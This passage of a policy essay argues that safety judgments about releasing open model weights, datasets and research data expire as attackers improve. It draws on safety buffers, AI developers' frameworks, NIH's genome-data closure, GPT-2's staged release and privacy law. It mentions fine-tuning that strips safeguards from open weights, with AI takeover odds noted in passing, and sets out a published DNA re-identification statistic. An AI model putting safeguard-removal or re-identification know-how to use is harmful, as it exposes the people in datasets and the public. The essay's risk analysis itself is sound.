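Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, a new encryption scheme will take 5 years to install, and a working attack on the current scheme is 15 years away. The hospital is already too late, because someone who saves an encrypted message today will be able to read it 5 years before it stops being sensitive. For a message saved just before the switch, the gap is 10 years.

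The rule also applies to other releases. A dataset that nobody can re-encrypt or recall is unsafe to release if its contents will stay sensitive longer than attackers will need to identify the people in it. For model weights, x is the time until newer models make the old ones useless to an attacker.

AI developers can't copy the cryptographers' method directly. Adding bits to a key barely inconveniences honest users, but making a model less capable takes away much of its value. Cryptographers can also measure an attack by the number of steps it needs, while nobody has an equally good measure of how far a model is from helping cause a disaster.

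### Safety buffers in equivalent compute

Compute-equivalent gain, described earlier, is one attempt at such a measure. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means starting protective measures at a capability level below the one thought to be dangerous. If post-training enhancements may later improve a model as much as ten times more training compute would, a developer can treat the model as dangerous once it comes within a factor of ten of the dangerous level.

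Anthropic's 2023 policy included a buffer. The company planned tests that would give a warning when a model's "effective compute" was still a sixth of the level that would cause concern. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic would test again each time effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

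Suppose a model barely passes, at one-sixth of the dangerous level. After its effective compute grows fourfold, it is at two-thirds of that level. The model is still below it, but only a factor of 1.5 remains to cover errors in the tests and techniques the testers didn't know about.

That buffer was meant to last from one test to the next. If the developer publishes the weights, it has to last as long as anyone might misuse them. The gain from reasoning training alone could exceed a sixfold buffer. More generally, if new techniques improve a fixed model by a factor of g each year, a buffer of B lasts

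log B ÷ log g years.

With g = 3, a sixfold buffer lasts about 1.6 years, and a ten-year buffer would need to be about 59,000-fold. Hardly any useful model could meet that standard. The calculation is probably too pessimistic over ten years, because the gains from improving one old model may run out. But it shows why a buffer for a hosted model can't simply carry over to open weights.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. It said that specific methods can become outdated, and that the science of testing was not mature enough to say exactly how large the buffer should be. It also extended the interval for checking post-training improvements from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Anthropic was right that the number had a weak basis, but a developer without a number can more easily decide, after seeing the results,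 that the remaining margin is large enough.

### Forecasting what testers have missed

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required forecasts instead of the fixed buffer. It asked staff to estimate how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve, and how well the model would do on the same tests at the next round. A model passed only if it was unlikely to reach a dangerous level "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A technique counted as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or much special infrastructure.

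The policy also allowed for the possibility that someone might steal the model in the months after testing and improve it. An open-weight developer faces a similar question, except that other people are certain to have the model and can keep improving it indefinitely. Anthropic conceded that estimating such effects was very difficult and called its forecasts informal. It also noted that a model with public weights might be unable to pass its tests for resistance to misuse, because fine-tuning easily removes the safeguards.

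Developers can check these forecasts by writing down an expected score before each round of tests and comparing it with the result. They will learn whether they usually underestimate progress, and can then base the next buffer on their past errors rather than on a guess.

### Testing against a stronger attacker than exists

A tester can also imitate some of the advantages that later attackers will have. Anthropic did this in 2023 by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It reasoned that someone could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds much more often. Under this rule, such a model has a 65% chance of passing the task, since 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

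Each attempt had a budget of about $1,000, roughly the cost of a human expert for eight hours. Testers were to raise the budget if they knew of improvements they had not yet made. Falling prices may be another reason to raise it. At the rates of decline that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a tester who spends $5,000 to $10,000 today can do roughly what an attacker will be able to do for $1,000 next year. To imitate an attacker two years ahead, the tester would need to spend $25,000 to $100,000. A larger budget accounts for cheaper computing and more efficient models, but not for a new technique that nobody has thought of.

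*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to published weights. It comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. The framework distinguishes between ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. An open release reaches all of them at once. A well-resourced team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, which ordinary users can then download without special skill.

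Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by what the best-resourced of these actors could get out of it, and treating open weights as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a hosted model. They want testers to modify the weights, as OpenAI did in its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, because prompting the unmodified model shows only the minimum of what it can do. But testers in 2026 can use only current methods, so they cannot establish the worst case for 2030.

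The result also depends on which attacker the testers have in mind. Zhang (2026) found in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave this vague, and proposes that they write down six things before testing: the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and networks, money, and time horizon. Medical researchers similarly commit to an analysis plan before a trial so that they can't adjust it to suit the results. A developer could describe both a present-day attacker and one two years from now, and test the model against each.

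No such test can prove that a model is safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that present tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to clearly rule out the next level of danger. A developer that requires proof of safety before release will therefore never release a capable model, so developers have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

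### What the current frameworks require

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out how the company meets the frontier AI laws of California and the European Union. OpenAI published it in May alongside its older Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis of its approach. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table compares how the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the Code of Practice, and the policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind allow for later improvements.

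| Document | Allowance for later capability |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. No fixed buffer and no required forecast of elicitation gains. |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | The company treats what one round of elicitation finds as a minimum, adds safety margins, and records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk may no longer hold. |
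| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Alert thresholds that should give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level between assessments. The company may test more often or move the thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small. |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Safety margins that allow for improvements after the assessment and for abilities the tests missed. Developers must also record foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. |

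Anthropic used a numerical buffer in 2023 and informal forecasts in 2024, and has since moved to regular reports that include neither. Frequent reports are useful to a company that can change or withdraw its models, but would be much less useful to one that publishes weights.

The EU Code comes closest to requiring developers to consider whether a safety judgment will expire. Under its rule on conditions, a developer could record, for example, that its justification fails if someone finds a technique that gives more than a fivefold compute-equivalent gain. But neither the Code nor any of the three companies' documents specifies how large a margin should be, and a developer can satisfy the rule with a condition as vague as "a significant advance in elicitation".

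Google DeepMind recognises that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company's own testers do, so it wants the tests to be conservative. Under its framework, a model that reaches none of the listed danger levels is acceptable for deployment. If a model reaches one, the company can still publish the weights if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. Tse and colleagues recommend setting a lower danger level for open weights, but the framework doesn't do this.

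Two of the companies define their danger levels against a fixed year, which avoids the moving baseline described earlier. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat with the help available from the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a similar comparison with a world that has only the AI models of 2023. Small improvements since those years are therefore counted together. The fixed year applies only to measuring capability, so a company can still cite its rivals when it decides what to release.

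The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler note that an explanatory passage in the Act counts computing used for enhancements before deployment toward this total. The passage leaves out enhancements that other people make after deployment, which can matter more for open weights. Heim and Koessler would count only the initial training, because outsiders may fine-tune a model many times and nobody could keep recalculating the total.

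### A published estimate for open weights

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is one of the few people who have tried to quantify the harms and benefits of releasing dangerous open weights. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, he considered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological weapons. He estimated that publishing the weights of such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-protected closed models had this ability.

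Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt assumed that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and that the open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 percentage points or some pandemics deadlier than COVID-19. The figure is therefore accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, and Greenblatt stresses that it depends heavily on the number of moderately competent terrorists.

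Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, open release would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% more than closed release of the same models. He doubted that the ordinary benefits are that large.

Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because open weights make the public more aware of what AI can do and let outside researchers study how to keep AI systems under control. He thought there was roughly a 30% chance that AI systems would take over from humans, and put the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.

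On those figures, the expected deaths come to about 1.6 billion. Open release would have to reduce that number by only one part in 16,000 to offset 100,000 deaths. If the later danger is a thousand times smaller, the reduction would have to be about 6%, which seems unlikely to come from one year's extra research. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on how likely one thinks an AI takeover is, and on whether open weights reduce that danger. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also increase it by helping more people build powerful AI.

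He still didn't advocate releasing the models, and described doing so as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He thought an AI company that published such weights on its own authority would be acting aggressively. He expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up AI research by around half or sustain and copy themselves without human help.

Greenblatt compares open release with closed models, but controlled access could provide some of the benefits of open release. He notes that the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. The expected deaths from open release would hardly change, so controlled access could turn a narrow case for release into a case against it.

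### The objection that forecasts are poor

Critics can fairly say that nobody knows enough to estimate the terms of the lifetime sum. Researchers have misjudged which CAPTCHAs would last, and Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer. A developer who multiplies three guesses for each of ten years may produce a precise but meaningless figure.

But a releaser can't avoid forecasting. Relying on today's test alone amounts to predicting that attackers won't improve, which has been a poor prediction in most of the cases considered so far. The forecast doesn't have to be precise. In the two-year example, waiting beats releasing now if the chance of a dangerous capability is above 11%, so two people who put it at 15% and 40% should both prefer to wait.

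A forecast can be useful even when the event doesn't happen. In 2015 Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that quantum computers would break important encryption by 2026, and an even chance by 2031. No such attack is known, and by Mosca's estimate there was a six-in-seven chance of none by 2026. People who began replacing their encryption in response did so as insurance against a plausible danger, and the lack of an attack so far doesn't show that they were wrong.

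Poor forecasts are a reason to prefer choices that work tolerably well across many possibilities. The table repeats the two-year example with different chances of danger.

| Chance of danger | Release now | Wait | Controlled access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 9.5 | 14.75 |
| 20% | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| 40% | −20 | 6 | 13 |

Controlled access is almost as good as immediate release when the danger is unlikely, and far better when it is likely. This advantage would shrink if the controls leaked or kept out most of the useful work. Otherwise, someone with little confidence in any forecast has a good reason to choose controlled access.

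### The objection that everything looks unsafe eventually

Given enough time, someone will probably find a way to misuse almost any capable model, detailed dataset or important discovery. If releasers have to consider every future attacker, it might seem that nobody should publish anything.

However, an attack that eventually becomes possible may do little harm by then. Suppose an attack becomes certain and would do 10 units of harm in its first year, but the value of the stolen information halves every two years. Even if attackers exploit it forever, the total harm is only about 34 units. If defences also improve, most of the damage occurs between the first workable attack and a good defence.

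Delaying a release can avoid much of that interval without giving up the release. In the table at the start of this section, releasing immediately was worth 37 and never releasing was worth 0. Waiting until the start of year five gives six years of benefits, worth 60, minus an expected harm of 9, for a total of 51. The US government also uses a long delay for census returns, which it opens to the public after 72 years, when many of the people they describe have died.

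Z.AI briefly delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 because it was concerned about dangerous uses, according to Tse and colleagues. It first let selected security partners evaluate the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing the safety evaluations and release preparations. This sequence gives defenders a head start and lets the developer stop the release if a partner finds something serious.

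A delay helps only if the attack becomes less harmful or defences improve while the developer waits. Greenblatt thought much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the added danger from models that help amateurs make biological weapons. A developer could wait until such screening is in place instead of choosing an arbitrary date. If a discovery stays dangerous and has no expected defence, waiting a few years only postpones the harm, and permanent control or refusal may be justified.

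Tse and colleagues make the acceptable level of capability depend on a society's resilience, so a model that is too dangerous today may become acceptable later. They also argue that open weights can help build that resilience, because defenders can adapt the model and run it on their own systems. If so, delaying the release also delays some of the defences. Giving hospitals, software maintainers and other defenders early access would reduce this problem, but the developer would have to choose who gets it, and small organisations could easily miss out.

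The benefits lost during a delay can also outweigh the harm avoided. If the attacks in the first table did only a third as much damage, releasing at once would be worth 79 and waiting until year five would be worth 57. The loss falls on researchers and patients who would have gained from an earlier release, though they may be impossible to identify. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary restrictions based on training compute, provided regulators can lift any that prove unnecessary.

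## Should release decisions be revisited, and what can still be done?

Delaying is an option only before release, and the options after that depend on what was released. A website can quickly replace a CAPTCHA that AI can now solve, and a company can restrict a model that runs on its own computers. An archive can delete a dataset from its own site, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Nobody can recall a scientific paper or model weights once they are published, so people who come to doubt the original safety judgment can only warn others, make copies harder to get or build defences.

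Casper and colleagues note that a released model becomes much less accessible when its host stops offering it. The NTIA, the US government's adviser on telecommunications and information policy, pointed out in a 2024 report on open weights that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown demand has a better chance of working. But a developer can give up the option of a takedown from the start, as the French company Mistral AI did when it released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

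### The genome data that NIH closed and reopened

In 2008 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, took down data it had put online months earlier. Ten years later it reopened access to most data of that kind.

The files contained pooled results from studies comparing the DNA of people with and without a disease. They gave the share of the group with each DNA letter at many thousands of positions where people commonly differ by one letter, but included no individual's genome. Geneticists had assumed that pooling hid who had taken part.

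Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that it did not. Their method requires a DNA profile of the person an attacker is looking for, and letter frequencies for a reference population of similar ancestry. At each position, it computes

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|.

Here Y is the frequency of a letter in the person's DNA (0, 0.5 or 1), P is its frequency in the reference population, and M is its frequency in the pool. D averages about zero if the person isn't in the pool, but tends to be positive if they are, because their DNA has pulled M slightly towards Y.

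In a pool of 1,000 people, one person moves each frequency by less than a thousandth, while the accident of who else took part can move it by about a hundredth. A single position therefore reveals almost nothing. But the person's DNA always pulls the pool towards itself, whereas the accidents largely cancel out, so the evidence accumulates. With s independent positions and a pool of N people, its strength in standard errors is roughly

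√(s/N).

For 1,000 people, that is about 3 with 10,000 positions and about 22 with 500,000. Real evidence is weaker because people tend to inherit neighbouring positions together.

NIH's judgment was mistaken from the start. When the files went online in January 2008, chips that could read hundreds of thousands of positions were already on sale, and the attack needed no new mathematics. In *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009), a collection of expert responses, an international genomics consortium wrote that the result followed from basic statistical theory yet had gone "completely unrecognised".

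Homer and colleagues warned NIH in July. On 25 August, four days before their paper came out, NIH removed the files from the public parts of its databases. NIH (2008) explained that researchers could still apply for the data if they agreed to protect its confidentiality. The Wellcome Trust in Britain and the Broad Institute in Boston also withdrew similar files. NIH could not get back the copies people had already downloaded. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DNA profiles blocked from public access*, 140 people or institutions had downloaded the data, and the databases covered more than 60,000 patients.

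The danger was fairly limited. An attacker needed a person's genetic profile covering at least 10,000 positions, which few people outside research could obtain at the time, and would learn only that the person belonged to a certain group, such as patients with a particular disease. NIH knew of no such attack on its data. It also warned that similar results were already public in journals, presentations and other databases.

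Some people thought NIH had acted too late, while others thought it was obstructing research to prevent a minimal risk. Brad Malin, who studies genetic privacy, said in American Scientist's *DNA Research Commons Scaled Back* that the new procedure would hinder ordinary researchers looking for correlations. The Harvard geneticist George Church argued that some authorised users would share the data anyway, and that studies should recruit people who accept full disclosure. Martin Bobrow, a geneticist at Cambridge, supported keeping the restrictions for now and hoped that another 12 months would be enough to develop a proportionate response.

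It took until November 2018. *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green, 2018) explained that after consulting researchers and the public, NIH expected large benefits from open access and little risk to privacy. NIH knew of nobody who had matched a person to a study in this way, except researchers showing that it was possible.

The attack still worked in 2018, and consumer DNA tests had probably made it easier by giving more people genetic profiles, but NIH had changed its mind about the harm. Journals and other databases had also kept publishing pooled results throughout the closure, so reopening NIH's files added less risk. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because someone who discovers a participant's illness has little reason to announce it, and the participant may never find out.

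NIH kept extra protection for sensitive studies, such as those of isolated communities or stigmatising traits. Institutions had six months to identify them. If an institution asked for more time, the study's results would stay closed, according to UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy* (2018). *Potential risks and solutions for sharing genome summary data from African populations* points out that the new policy also covered NIH-funded research in Africa, although NIH had based it on consultations in the United States.

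A judgment that something is too dangerous to publish can therefore also become outdated. NIH closed the data within weeks but took a decade to reopen it, and the delay hindered researchers.

### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI planned its reviews in advance when it released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. In February it published a version with 124 million parameters but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion, because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (quoted in ADTmag, *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November.

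*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release of GPT-2, describes the intervals between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits. Four research organisations studied the larger models before OpenAI released them. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* stated in August that these organisations' findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change the release plan.

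OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, from November, describes a survey in which Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found the models' texts. The average scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release. But comparing each model only with the previous one can understate the total change, and the full model, though only 0.19 points above the August version, was 0.84 above the May version.

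Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, although the company had said in August a practical system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Withholding the full model had also become less useful. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other organisations had released larger models. The marginal risk of release had fallen even though GPT-2 was as capable as before. OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had released its own language model gradually, praised the intention but told MIT Technology Review he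 questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

Although OpenAI couldn't withdraw a version it had already published, staged release let it stop before publishing the next one. The nine-month process gave researchers time to look for early misuse, but not enough time to learn what people could do with the weights using later techniques.

### Rules that put a date on anonymity

Privacy rules already recognise that anonymity can expire. US hospitals can share health records much more freely once they have de-identified them under the privacy rule of HIPAA, a 1996 health insurance law. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* explains the two ways to do this.

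Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 listed kinds of identifier and must not know of a way to identify patients from the rest. The list does not change when attackers get better at using other clues. Under Expert Determination, an expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small. According to the guidance reproduced in HealthBlawg's *OCR Releases HIPAA Privacy Rule Guidance on De-Identifying PHI* (2012), the rule "does not explicitly require" an expiration date for this certification, but some experts issue "time-limited certifications". They estimate how computing power and access to other data will change, then choose a period during which the records should remain reasonably protected.

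The expert's assurance expires at the end of that period, but this doesn't mean that the records have become identifiable. The time limit is useful for a hospital that sends out new records every month, because it can re-examine the next batch. It can't recover earlier batches unless a contract obliges the recipients to return or delete them.

Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. The relevant factors are cost, time, the technology available when the data is processed, and "technological developments". Under the GDPR, even storing data counts as processing, so a file that was anonymous when an archive received it can become personal data on the archive's disk. Anyone covered by the law who keeps a copy would then arguably acquire legal duties towards the people in it.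 This makes the GDPR unusual in reaching copies that the original publisher no longer controls, though it won't stop people who are willing to break the law.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives more practical instructions. In *About this guidance*, published in March 2025, it asks organisations to reduce the chance of identification to a "sufficiently remote level". According to Taylor Wessing's *New ICO guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, organisations that rely on data being anonymous should periodically review whether it still is, and watch for new technology and newly public datasets that make identification more likely. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that they must document the result. The guidance may change. According to a notice in the ICO's *Anonymisation*, the regulator is reviewing it because of a data law that received Royal Assent in June 2025.

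### What happens after an AI release

Tse and colleagues list changes after which a developer should re-test a model instead of relying on its earlier assessment, including changes to its training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools, agent abilities and release method. This list works well for a developer preparing a new version, but less well for weights that are already public, because an outsider may discover a better way to use them even if the developer has changed nothing.

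Tse and colleagues also want developers to periodically review whether accumulated progress has changed the level of capability at which release is acceptable, but they don't set an interval. They accept that a developer can't undo the release of a model that a later assessment puts in the "Red Zone", their category for unacceptable risk. Others, such as hosting platforms and people building defences, then have to respond.

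The developer may not know that misuse has begun. Tse and colleagues suggest that companies share warnings and look for indirect signs, such as modified versions that people upload to public sites or abuse of similar hosted models. These methods can reveal common kinds of misuse, but they can't show what someone does with a private copy.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to requiring developers to reassess old models. A developer that follows the Code must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. However, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, explain that the Code's drafters recognised that open-weight models are hard to monitor. For these models, the Code emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users. Tse and colleagues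 add that someone who modifies a model significantly can become its provider under EU rules. This extends responsibility to some downloaded copies, provided the regulator can identify who modified them.

California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. Such a review could lead a company to treat its next model more cautiously, but it doesn't by itself require the company to re-test each model it has already published.

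In 2024, the NTIA advised the US government to monitor the risks of open-weight models and prepare to act, rather than restrict the models immediately. It warned that, without better monitoring, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after the models were released. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had commissioned the report, removing the mandate behind its advice. That July, Özcan and colleagues found that no enforceable US framework specifically covered open-weight models.

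The NTIA's report also shows why monitoring was a good idea. Its 2024 chapter *Public Safety* concluded that no model at the time helped people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more than public information already did, but acknowledged that the risks might change. Less than two years later, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with language models did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, so the 2024 conclusion is now outdated.

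| Rule or recommendation | What leads to a review | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, time-limited certificate | A date the expert chooses | None, unless a contract provides for it |
| GDPR and UK guidance | New technology or data, and periodic review | Holders covered by the law may have new duties |
| Tse and colleagues | A change to the model or its release, and periodic review | Platforms and defenders can respond, but copies remain |
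| EU Code of Practice | Reason to think the justification has failed | Warnings, and duties for some who modify the model |
| California's SB 53 | At least once a year | None directly |

Laws can also limit what people do with a copy. In 2009 Bobrow proposed clear penalties for deliberately re-identifying people in research data. He recognised that a national law would not stop a malicious person in a distant country, but it would make using the result much riskier for an insurer or government agency in the participant's own country. He thought there was little risk of harm without such users. The penalty could apply even to someone who copied the data before the law existed, as long as the re-identification came afterwards.

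### The parts of a workable review

A useful review needs someone responsible for it, a date, events that would trigger it early, a new test and an agreed response. The table shows how this might work for a set of edited interviews and for an open-weight model.

| Part | Edited interviews | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The archive that hosts them, with a named successor | A named team at the developer, with its own budget |
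| Date | One year after release | Before the safety buffer is likely to run out |
| Review trigger | A new model identifies 10 percentage points more speakers on a fixed public test | A new technique gives more than a threefold compute-equivalent gain |
| Re-test | Current agents attack the same sample as before | Testers fine-tune the same weights with current methods |
| Agreed action | Close open access, and tell participants and downloaders | Stop hosting, warn platforms and defenders, and tighten the rules for the next release |

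NIH could act quickly in 2008 because it ran the databases itself. With open weights, the developer, the hosting site and the people who modify the model may each expect someone else to act. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question. Naming an owner at release lets researchers know whom to contact, though it doesn't settle legal liability.

A release decision needs a scheduled review date because auxiliary data accumulates gradually, without any single event that would alert the owner. It also needs a trigger for earlier review, because a breakthrough such as reasoning training can come a month after the last review. The trigger should be something outsiders can check, such as a threshold score on a public test, because a developer can endlessly dispute whether there has been "a significant advance".

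The re-test should use the same sample and scoring each time, unlike the four attacks on Anthropic's interviews. An archive could measure the trend directly by running each year's best agent on the same 200 transcripts. If it has kept the participants' names, it can also check every answer, which outside researchers could not do. The file of names then needs strict protection, because anyone who stole it could identify the participants without a re-identification attack.

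Agreeing beforehand how to respond to a failed test matters because, once the test has failed, the releaser has many reasons to explain the result away. Anthropic may have been right to leave its interviews online after Li's warning, but outsiders could not have predicted that decision from a published rule.

The agreed action may depend on knowing who has copies. An archive can ask people to register before downloading, which takes little effort and lets it contact them later. A draft NIH policy on research data (NIH, 2025) doesn't count registration alone as controlled access, which is right because anyone can give a false name. But most people who download a dataset are probably honest researchers, and many would delete or lock away their copies if the archive explained why.

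Restrictions need review dates as well. When an archive closes a dataset, it could commit to reopening it after two years unless the owner renews the closure and explains why. If NIH had done this in 2008, it would have had to reconsider the closure several times before 2018.

### How often a review is worth its cost

Nobody can afford to re-test everything that anyone has ever published. Let c be the cost of one review, λ the yearly chance that the safety judgment expires, and S the harm per year that the agreed action would prevent after expiry. If reviews take place every T years, an expiry goes unnoticed for T/2 years on average. The yearly cost of reviewing and of noticing late is therefore about

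c/T + λ × S × T/2,

which is lowest when

T = √(2c ÷ (λ × S)).

Suppose a review costs $5,000, the judgment has a 10% chance of expiring each year, and the action would prevent $100,000 of harm a year. The best interval between reviews is then one year. If the review costs $50,000, it is about three years. The formula assumes that expiry is unlikely within any one interval. The inputs are rough guesses, but the square root reduces the effect of errors in them. For example, someone who underestimates the preventable harm fourfold will review half as often as they should.

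S includes only the harm that the response would prevent. If the release has been widely copied and no defence exists, S is close to zero, and the owner should spend the money on something else. Reviewers should start with releases that still contain sensitive information and where a response could still prevent harm. For example, they should review a dataset that people download from a single archive before one that thousands of people have already copied.

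AI has also made some reviews cheap. Li's attack cost less than 50 cents a transcript, so trying it on all 1,250 Anthropic interviews would cost less than $625, plus the time to check the results. Testing whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory costs far more; the trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million. For such risks, reviewers could run cheap tests on a computer first, and run a full trial only if those tests showed a large change.

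A review can also be worthwhile when a release can't be undone. If OpenAI repeated its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss and found it much more capable than in 2025, it couldn't recall the model. But it would learn how much its original test had missed, and could leave a larger safety margin when deciding whether to release another.

### When withdrawal attracts attention

When an organization takes something down, people learn that it may be worth having. NIH removed its files before the paper appeared, but within days the *Los Angeles Times* reported what the agency had removed and why.

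Suppose n people would try to misuse a release, and withdrawing it stops a share w of those who look for it from finding a copy. If the publicity attracts m more people, the number who succeed changes from n to (n + m) × (1 − w). Withdrawal helps only if

m/n < w ÷ (1 − w).

If withdrawal stops half of the people who look for a copy, it helps unless the publicity at least doubles the number looking. If copies are so common that withdrawal stops only a tenth, an 11% increase in that number cancels the benefit.

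This objection is therefore strong for a famous dataset or a popular model, but weak for a file that few people have copied. The owner can also make withdrawal less conspicuous. For example, an archive that moves all its interview collections to controlled access on a fixed schedule doesn't reveal which one has just failed a test. NIH closed access to the pooled results from all its studies at the same time, so an attacker could not infer that any particular study was especially exposed.

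Publicly withdrawing a hazardous scientific paper would usually do more harm than good, since copies would remain in many libraries and the retraction would identify the paper as dangerous. Reviewers can instead tell people who build defences what to prepare for, without naming the paper in public. For example, companies that make DNA can add a sequence to their screening software without publishing the reason.

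### Releasers who won't review, or no longer exist

A releaser gains little from discovering that its old safety judgment no longer holds. The people in a dataset bear most of the harm, while a releaser that reports the problem may face bad publicity or a lawsuit, which it can avoid by never looking for problems. Most AI developers' safety practices are also voluntary, and Özcan and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't check whether a company has followed its own framework.

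Funders, journals and hosting sites can change these incentives by requiring a review plan before they fund, publish or host a release. In its December 2025 draft, NIH proposed that data shared before the new policy takes effect "should be assessed for risk" but need not be put under control. The provision sets no deadline and doesn't require researchers to act on what they find. NIH could strengthen it by requiring researchers to complete the assessment before they receive their next grant.

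Regulators could also be more lenient with a publisher that finds and reports that its safety judgment has expired than with one that never checked. To qualify, the publisher would have to show that it had considered the attackers that existed at the time of release. Otherwise, careless publishers would claim that every mistake was a sound judgment that had since expired.

Some releasers no longer exist or don't respond. Enron can't review the release of its employees' emails, and most of the browser extension developers whom Carlini and colleagues contacted did not reply. For new releases, an archive can require the depositor to name a successor, or take over the review itself if the depositor closes. Older releases have no such arrangement, but a hosting site, a library or a public agency could take over reviewing those that still matter, starting with files that expose living people.

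An adopter doesn't need the releaser's permission to warn the people at risk. The models that found 708 Social Security numbers in the Kennedy files could help the government list the people to contact. Warning people in an anonymized dataset is harder because the adopter would first have to re-identify them. It would need legal authority to do so and a secure place to keep the names, and some of its warnings would go to the wrong people.
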